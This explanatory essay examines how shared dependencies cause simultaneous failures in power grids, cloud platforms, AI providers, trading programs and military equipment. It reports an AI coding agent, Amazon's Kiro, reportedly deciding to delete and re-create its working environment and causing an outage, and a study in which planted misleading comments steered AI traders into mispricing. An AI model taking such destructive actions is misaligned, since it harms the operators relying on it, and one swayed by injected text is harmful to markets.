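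The inverters responded to the short circuit itself and would have done so even if every other inverter had kept running, so almost none of this was a cascade. The grid absorbed the loss, and its frequency recovered after about seven minutes. But in NERC's simulations of a grid with more solar power, one fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to voltages below 0.9 per unit. The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they trip on low frequency, which should prevent that mistake but has not ended the wider problem. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists a loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power after a single fault in March 2024.

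Data centres have since responded alike too, but by disconnecting demand rather than supply. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment at each end tried three times to reconnect the line, in case the fault had cleared. The initial fault and these attempts caused six brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, and data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to their backup supplies.

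Many of the data centres had controls that count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, the controls disconnect the data centre from the grid until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand, 84 per cent of the total loss, disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Reclosing a line repeatedly to restore it after a passing fault is sensible, and so is disconnecting computers from an unstable grid to protect them. Neither the line's owner nor a data centre's owner would have found the danger by inspecting only its own equipment.

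Losing demand raises frequency and voltage. This time frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down from 1.07 per unit by disconnecting capacitors. The loss did not spread, so data centres responding alike caused nearly all of it.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 included a small cascade. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure removed another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected at once. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect, removing another 1,099 MW. The ratio of the second wave to the first suggests a λ of about 0.37. If further waves had followed at that ratio, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but the disconnections stopped after the second wave. PJM gives the overall loss as about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because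 some data centres had already returned. Most of the loss was again a common response, but the second wave depended on the high voltage that the first had caused.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 resulted from both devices responding alike and a cascade of failures. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises a European expert panel's final report. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, both countries' entire consumption at the time.

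Half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
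| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When many of them reduced output, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing it altogether, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The three waves of disconnections were successively larger, as in a cascade with λ above 1. However, λ can't be measured cleanly from these waves, because the voltage was also rising for other reasons.

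The common response came from the rules and settings. Spain allowed its main grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Some generators only had to stay connected up to that same 435, so there was practically no margin between a voltage the grid permitted and one that could disconnect a plant. Some plants also had trip settings below the required level, or no delay to let a brief peak pass. Unlike for the California fire, the two parts cannot be separated in megawatts, because a plant's setting determined how easily an earlier trip could disconnect it.

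*Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from a panel at ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, states that there was "not a single root cause". Conventional power stations had also controlled voltage worse than they should have. Staff had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel's simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

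Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe the political argument that followed about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. The panel's findings support neither side fully. The renewable plants' fixed response, which resulted from a rule, made the voltage rise worse. The panel recommends that generators actively control voltage instead. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of the settings that had disconnected generators incorrectly. It had an interest in drawing attention to the generators, but the panel later confirmed that many settings were wrong. The slow manual reactors, however, were a weakness in how the grid itself was operated.

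Some of the remedies would make systems more uniform. The panel wants Spain to adopt the European voltage range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, and wants operators to check that protection settings match the requirements. This is consistent with the evidence from California. Frequency control depends on many generators raising output together when frequency falls, so a common response can save a grid if it opposes the disturbance. A common response is dangerous when it adds to the disturbance and its threshold is close to normal operating conditions.

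A safeguard can pass every test of its function and still be useless against a different kind of failure. Load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. The original problem in that blackout was high voltage, and losing demand tends to raise voltage further, as the Virginia events show.

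### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. A *black start* means restarting a dead grid without power from outside it. Operators begin with a station that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric one, whose gates and controls need little power. It energises a nearby line, and the operators then connect some customers and another power station. They proceed in small steps, because a small mismatch between supply and demand can greatly change the frequency of such a small grid. Once several of these small grids are stable, the operators synchronise and join them.

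AEA reports that restoration in Iberia began with hydroelectric plants at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse. But several attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some black-start units were hard to start, and solar plants that operators could not control made islands unstable. Portugal's grid was back at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

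In 2003, parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Iberian recovery was quicker partly because France and Morocco still had power to send. Such help would not be available if a common-mode failure also disabled the neighbouring countries' grids.

### Power and telecommunications

Grid operators need telecommunications to coordinate the restoration of power, and telecommunications need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of mutual dependence. In the model, each station in a power network is paired with one server in a computer network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. If some power stations fail, their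 servers fail too. This cuts other servers off from the largest cluster, which disables the stations paired with them, and so on until the losses stop.

Suppose a fraction p of nodes survives the initial failure, and each node has k links on average, placed at random. The fraction P that still works at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node still has a link to the working cluster. It is squared because the node's partner must also have one. For a single network, the same formula applies without the square.

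With four links per node, a single network keeps a large working cluster until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. The paired networks collapse after an initial loss of about 39 per cent. At that point, the share of nodes still working in each network drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to practically none. A single network with the same initial loss would keep 54 per cent of its nodes working. A planner who studied either network alone would therefore expect far more nodes to survive, and would see little gradual decline to warn of the collapse.

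Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random failures better than one with evenly spread links. But when networks depend on each other, those with hubs are more fragile. One reason is that a hub in one network can fail because its partner in another, which may have very few links, has lost its connection.

The model exaggerates how tightly real networks depend on each other. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes its one-to-one pairing, in which every node needs exactly one partner. In practice, a telephone exchange may have a battery, and a power station can often run for a while without a data link. Later work by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), relaxed this assumption and found that with weak enough coupling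 the abrupt collapse becomes gradual. The model also assumes that only the largest cluster works, but the Iberian operators ran several separate islands during the restoration. Finally, its nodes can only work or fail, whereas the Virginia data centres disturbed the grid while their computers kept running on backup power.

The model also leaves out time, which matters a great deal because batteries run down. The Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and nothing in the panel's findings suggests that a loss of telecommunications contributed. During the restoration, though, voice links failed at power stations and at the companies that run local power networks, and Power Magazine lists this among the factors that slowed recovery. The grid operators' own systems kept working. The panel now recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on public networks. Twenty-four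 hours would have been enough for the Iberian blackout, but not for the 2003 blackout in parts of the United States, where people waited two days for power.

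## What do the firms of an automated economy all depend on?

Otherwise unrelated firms share other services besides electricity and telecommunications. A supermarket, a bank and a hospital may all depend on the same satellites to keep time, the same cloud company to run their software and the same AI developer's models to answer their customers.

### Seven shared layers

Most customers draw their electricity from a single grid, so their supply is as concentrated as it can be. PJM's grid serves about 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. It includes Northern Virginia, where data centres have twice disconnected from the grid simultaneously. When a grid fails, equipment without a battery or generator stops at once, and the other layers start to use up their stored energy.

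Navigation satellites also serve as clocks. Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use their signals to keep distant equipment in step. Only four systems cover the whole world: the American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Using several of them adds less diversity than it seems to, because GPS, Galileo and the newer BeiDou satellites share a frequency, and their signals are so weak that one jammer can drown out all of them nearby. Working satellites can also cause harm by sending bad data. In January 2016, 15 GPS satellites broadcast a time that was off by 13 microseconds, which disrupted digital radio in parts of Britain. RTI International estimated for the US government in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day.

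The effects of a failure in chip supply would take longer to appear. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If TSMC's factories stopped, existing computers would keep running, but makers of cars, phones and servers would run out of parts over the following weeks and months.

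Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 30, 20 and 13 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the same quarter. Each company divides its cloud into regions, which are groups of data centres designed so that a failure in one region does not spread to others. When a region fails, the websites, payment systems and internal programs that run only there fail too.

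Firms also share the services that direct users to their websites and log them in. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into a numerical address, and login services check who someone is. IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet*, by the cybersecurity researcher Doug Jacobson, describes how companies have moved both to a few global platforms, along with email and protection against attacks. An email outage also slows recovery from other failures, because people need email to reset their passwords. One such platform, Cloudflare, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed its software around the world, and services including ChatGPT and X stopped loading.

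Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 40, 27 and 21 per cent of companies' spending on language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the ranking deserves more caution than the combined share of 88 per cent. The Financial Stability Board reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some technology companies now provide both the AI models and the infrastructure that runs them.

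The last layer is the industrial controllers that open valves and run motors in factories, power stations and waterworks. Different brands of controller can share the same software, which sales figures by brand don't show. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found at least 15 security flaws in CODESYS, a software kit for programming controllers. By their count, it was in about 1,000 types of device from more than 500 manufacturers. A plant that bought its main and backup controllers from different companies could still have the same flaws in both. When controllers fail, the plant stops unless someone can run it by hand.

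The layers also depend on one another. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky observe in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid and communications networks, and that AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Heise's *AWS Outage* adds that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

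AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to the address of DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that list the machines behind this address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest plan into DNS. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails. On that night they interfered with each other:

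1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor was clearing away old plans and deleted this one. DynamoDB's address was now blank, and the records were in a state that no Enactor could repair.

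From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that needed DynamoDB could not find it. The redundancy contributed to the failure, since a single Enactor would have had no other copy to collide with. Running the three copies in separate data centres gave no protection, because they all wrote to the same record.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages AWS's rented servers also relied on DynamoDB, and had been losing contact with its machines for more than two and a half hours. It now tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management system at 4:14 a.m.

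New servers could then start, but many had to wait for their network settings. Automatic health checks marked some of these servers as faulty and removed them, then returned them when the next check succeeded. This took working capacity out of service until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. Roughly four-fifths of that time came after engineers had repaired the original fault, because the common-mode failure had set off a cascade.

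Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But the failure also affected some customers elsewhere. Redshift, a data-analysis service, checked users' permissions through Northern Virginia, so customers in every region whose logins relied on that check could not run queries. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, then blocked legitimate customers because an account system returned invalid responses. The site's designers had planned for that system to stop responding, but not for invalid responses. AWS afterwards switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect, which shows that regions meant to fail separately had been relying on the same automation.

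### The Claude outages of 2026

Anthropic's Claude models answer customers, write software and carry out tasks for many companies. The table lists seven of the longer disruptions that affected several models or products. They are taken from Anthropic's (2026) status records for parts of the year and its notice *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Date | What was affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
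| 2 June | Several Claude services | 5 h 45 min, from first notice to resolution |
| 5 June | Five models | 17 min to 2 h 21 min, depending on the model |
| 16 July | Several models | 3 h 45 min, with most errors in the first hour |
| 12 August | Several models, later mainly Fable 5 | 4 h 17 min, from first notice to resolution |
| 14–15 August | Claude services, including Claude.ai | 4 h 11 min |
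| 24 August | Several models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 2 h 46 min |
| 13 November | Claude.ai, the API, Claude Code and other products | 2 h 29 min, from first notice to resolution |

During these periods, more requests than usual failed, but many still succeeded. Their reported length also depends on when the count starts and stops. Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* gives 3 hours 24 minutes for the outage of 24 August because it counts from Anthropic's first notice to its last.

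If a company had kept one Claude model as a backup for another on 5 June, both would have been failing for at least the first 17 minutes of the incident. A separate installation can be a more reliable backup. Claude for Government was unaffected by the 24 August outage, according to Free Press Journal.

Anthropic reported 99.46 per cent uptime for its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, over the 90 days to 26 August, which leaves nearly 12 hours of downtime. If a second provider were equally reliable and its outages were independent, both would be down at once for only about four minutes in 90 days. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because customers who switch away from a failed provider add to the load on the other. *Is Claude Still Down?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed unprecedented demand for an outage on 2 March.

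Some of Anthropic's disruptions began with its suppliers. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* reports that an upstream provider's error exposed a weakness in Anthropic's infrastructure in October 2025. Anthropic also recorded that Claude's tools for reading Microsoft mail and calendars returned errors for more than 24 hours during the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. A firm that had adopted Claude to depend less on Microsoft would still have lost those functions.

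The economic damage is much less clear. Users quoted in Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* described failed requests and automated work that stopped overnight. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warns that customer-support bots stop responding and data processing halts, but gives no measurements. The outages show that many firms depend on one provider, but not how much output those firms lost or how many could simply wait for service to return.

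### AI-written code as a shared supplier

In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of the company's projects, and Google's Sundar Pichai said that more than 30 per cent of his company's new code involved AI suggestions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. These figures can't be compared precisely, because the companies count different things and sell the tools they describe.

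If many firms use the same model to write code, the model's tendencies become a coupling factor among otherwise unrelated programs. More than a third of the 48 programs written by AI agents in the experiment probably contained the same fault. Such faults are harder to withdraw than a bad CrowdStrike file, because each firm's code differs and no supplier has a list of where the mistake occurs. They are also less likely to cause failures on the same day by accident, since each firm's program receives different inputs, but an attacker who recognised the mistake could look for it in every firm's programs.

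Amazon's outages are the best-documented test of whether this has started to happen, and the evidence is disputed. In March 2026, its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a meeting document, and that the reference to AI was missing from the later one.

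Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. It said only one involved an AI tool, and in that incident an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also denied that junior engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes an earlier dispute over Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused an outage in December 2025 when it decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the permissions that staff had given the tool, and said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts may be true, since an agent can only delete what its permissions allow. Amazon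 now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a risk in letting one person or tool act alone.

These accounts do not show that AI-written code caused Amazon's outages. Amazon has an interest in defending tools it sells, but the briefing note only lists AI among several factors and does not trace a failure to a particular line of code. The accounts also do not describe a common-mode failure from shared code, in which one model's mistake would disable several companies at once.

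### When trading programs act alike

Financial markets offer more examples of separate firms' programs acting alike. From 7 to 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others had unprecedented losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had recently done well. It lost about 6.9 per cent over those three days and regained most of that on 10 August. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their positions would have lost several times as much.

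Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. Those funds then sold to limit their losses, which pushed prices down further. The funds had separate owners and programs, but their similar strategies were a coupling factor, and the cascade spread through market prices. This explanation fits the pattern of losses, though Khandani and Lo inferred it without seeing the funds' trades.

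The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. According to a report by two US regulators, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and soon resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many other automated traders paused because prices had moved beyond their preset limits, much as California's solar inverters had paused when the voltage fell. With few buyers left, some shares traded for a cent. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and most prices recovered within about half an hour.

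Regulators worry that AI models could make such episodes more likely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also lists market correlations among AI's main risks. Its survey of members, which drew 28 responses, found that few authorities collect any data on these correlations. Financial firms still seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions, so authorities have time to start collecting this data.

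Experimental results on whether AI traders herd seem to conflict. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee took an experiment first run on finance professionals and repeated it with language models. Each trader had private information and could see what others had done. The models copied others less than the professionals did, following their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals.

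In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that reflected the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainders were correlated between models, more strongly for more capable ones. Averaging any number of models could reduce the variance of this remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

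The two findings are compatible because they concern different dangers. Traders who copy each other can start a cascade. If they instead interpret the same news in the same way, they have a common-mode failure when that interpretation is wrong. A model that relies on its own analysis avoids starting a cascade by copying, but it is still exposed to common-mode failure if every other firm's model reaches the same conclusions.

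Ross and colleagues then simulated markets that mixed AI traders with others who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, having more AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. But when every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming the asset was overvalued by 25 to 30 per cent, having more AI traders moved the price further from the true value. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

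This was a harsh test, because the comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate and each market contained copies of only one model. The experiment had no human traders for comparison, and people might have believed the comments too. The link between capability and correlation is based on just 21 pairs of models, with each of the seven models in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect the result considerably. *Machine Spirits* (2026) raises the opposite doubt about earlier experiments in which AI traders calmed markets, since those experiments may have included too few kinds of agent.

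### Could people take over by hand?

In November 2023, hackers disabled a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the utility's staff ran the station manually. That worked because the pumps had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. Automation may gradually leave utilities without staff who know how to do this.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least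 one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, but the study was observational and something else may have changed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced, which loss of skill alone would not easily explain. The study also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would recover if the AI were switched off for good.

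Some skills seem to last longer than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. If this is true of other work, staff in an outage may still know how to operate the equipment but take longer to decide what to do with it.

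Firms also need enough skilled people to cover an outage. Suppose an AI system handles 900 of an insurer's 1,000 daily claims and staff handle the other 100. After a one-day outage, 900 claims are waiting, and a system that can work at twice its usual rate clears them in a day. If the outage lasts 30 days, even staff who double their output fall behind by 800 claims a day, and 24,000 are waiting at the end. For now, many firms have more people to call on than this insurer. Roytburg reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in software and mathematics, but that only about 33 per cent are being automated.

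## What do the units of an automated military all depend on?

Armed forces standardise their equipment so that units can share ammunition, spare parts and training, but this means they also share any defects. When the United States entered the Second World War, its submarines' main torpedo, the Mark 14, had three defects. It ran about 10 feet deeper than the crew had set it, so it often passed under its target. Its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a hull squarely, as captains intended. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one Japanese tanker, and most of them struck it without exploding.

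Carrying more torpedoes helped little, since they all had the same faults. The faults also hid one another, because a torpedo that passes under a ship never hits it, so its contact exploder isn't tested. The Navy's testers missed the depth error partly because their depth recorder had a similar error. Officials at first blamed the submarine crews. The Navy did not correct all three faults until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

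Besides sharing weapon designs, today's units rely on the same satellites, navigation signals, data formats, target-recognition software, cloud platforms and AI models. A fault in one of these can affect units hundreds of miles apart.

### Satellites, signals and software

Ukrainian units use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to talk to each other and to watch video from drones. On 24 July 2025 the service failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, attributed the outage to a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Reuters reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without video. Starlink has thousands of satellites and can keep working after losing many of them, but they all depended on the same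 software, so having a spare terminal didn't help a unit during the outage.

In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry limited Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which disconnected Russian units that had obtained theirs illicitly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Ukrainian counterattacks that month were probably exploiting the disconnection. The news agency AFP calculated from the institute's data that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. The timing fits that explanation, but Russia was also restricting Telegram, a messaging service its soldiers used, so the effect of losing Starlink is hard to isolate.

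Weapons that rely on the same navigation signals are all exposed to the same jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a congressional panel in 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

Units that read a data format in the same way can all fail at once. In February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters flew west from Hawaii on their first deployment to the Pacific. As they crossed the international date line, where the date jumps and longitude switches from west to east, computer systems failed on all of them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts eight aircraft, while other accounts give six. Some computers must have kept running, because an F-22 needs one to stay under control, although Scharre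 writes that all onboard computer systems shut down. Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that the pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. An F-22 pilot who loses navigation can normally follow another F-22, but this time they had all lost it, so they followed their tankers, which were of a different design, back to Hawaii. Engineers fixed the code within 48 hours.

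A mix-up in shared data may also have contributed to a much worse accident on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Warships that exchange radar data give each aircraft a track number so that their crews can refer to the same aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a reconstruction in which the ship's combat system, Aegis, automatically replaced the airliner's number with one from another ship. The old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on that descending aircraft, which may be why several of them thought the climbing airliner was diving towards them. Ding also mentions a simpler explanation, that the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as falling altitude.

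Weapons that run copies of the same target-recognition software share its faults. Scharre describes an experiment with neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which usually recognised objects about as well as people do. But the networks also identified some images that look like static to a person as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools one weapon can use it against every weapon with the same network.

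### How many suppliers does the Pentagon have?

Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud platform. In FedScoop's *Cloud One*, a 2023 commentary, the platform's leaders said it hosted about 100 applications, including one that keeps the medical records of military dogs. Others are closer to combat. According to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (2026), one combines air-defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

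Reuters' sources said the Air Force had found the breach within the previous month or so, while upgrading the system. One said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part from which administrators manage the rest. Cloud One combines the services of four different companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet, but if one control plane manages all four services, a hacker who controls it does not need to break into them separately.

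The response to the breach caused the disruption by blocking updates to applications on the platform while technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. One breach therefore left many unrelated programs unpatched, though there is no report that the applications stopped working. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data, and the Air Force declined to discuss the breach.

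The same companies appear in other layers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, since December 2022. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists eight companies that will supply AI for classified networks: those four, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms* reports that the AI is meant to combine data, improve battlefield awareness and support decisions.

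Eight suppliers may provide far fewer than eight independent models. Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia are better known for the data centres and chips that models run on than for their own models. The official list also does not show how much each company's AI is used, so the military could rely mostly on one model. SpaceX now supplies both AI and satellite links, so a dispute with the company could affect both. Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes, as the tests on leading models showed.

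Anthropic is missing from the list. Axios reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only leading AI model on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon began removing Claude. But The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report from March that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and still in use in the bombing campaign in Iran. The Pentagon signed its new agreements on 1 May. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven companies that day and does not include Oracle.

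The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In August a federal judge in California called it illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing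 Bid*, 2026).

The fear the majority accepted involves a shared cause of failure, because one change by the supplier could affect every unit that uses the model. Anthropic told the California court that it cannot alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. If that is true, a change could arrive only with a new version, which the Pentagon could test first. But the eight replacements carry the same risk, because their makers also decide what goes into the next version.

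Removing a supplier also disrupts every unit and contractor that relied on its product. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing by 17 former officials, who point to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. However, the Pentagon now has agreements with eight suppliers for networks where it had apparently depended on one.

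### Do soldiers make more varied mistakes than machines?

Scharre's 2016 paper compares autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once activated, with semi-autonomous ones, which need a person's approval for each target. His argument has five steps:

1. Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.
2. People in the same situation often decide differently, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.
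3. An autonomous weapon that goes wrong can keep attacking until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition.
4. Testing cannot find every flaw, because complex software has too many possible states and an enemy will search for the flaws that testers missed.
5. Even if an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than a person, a whole fleet could therefore attack the wrong targets before anyone intervenes.

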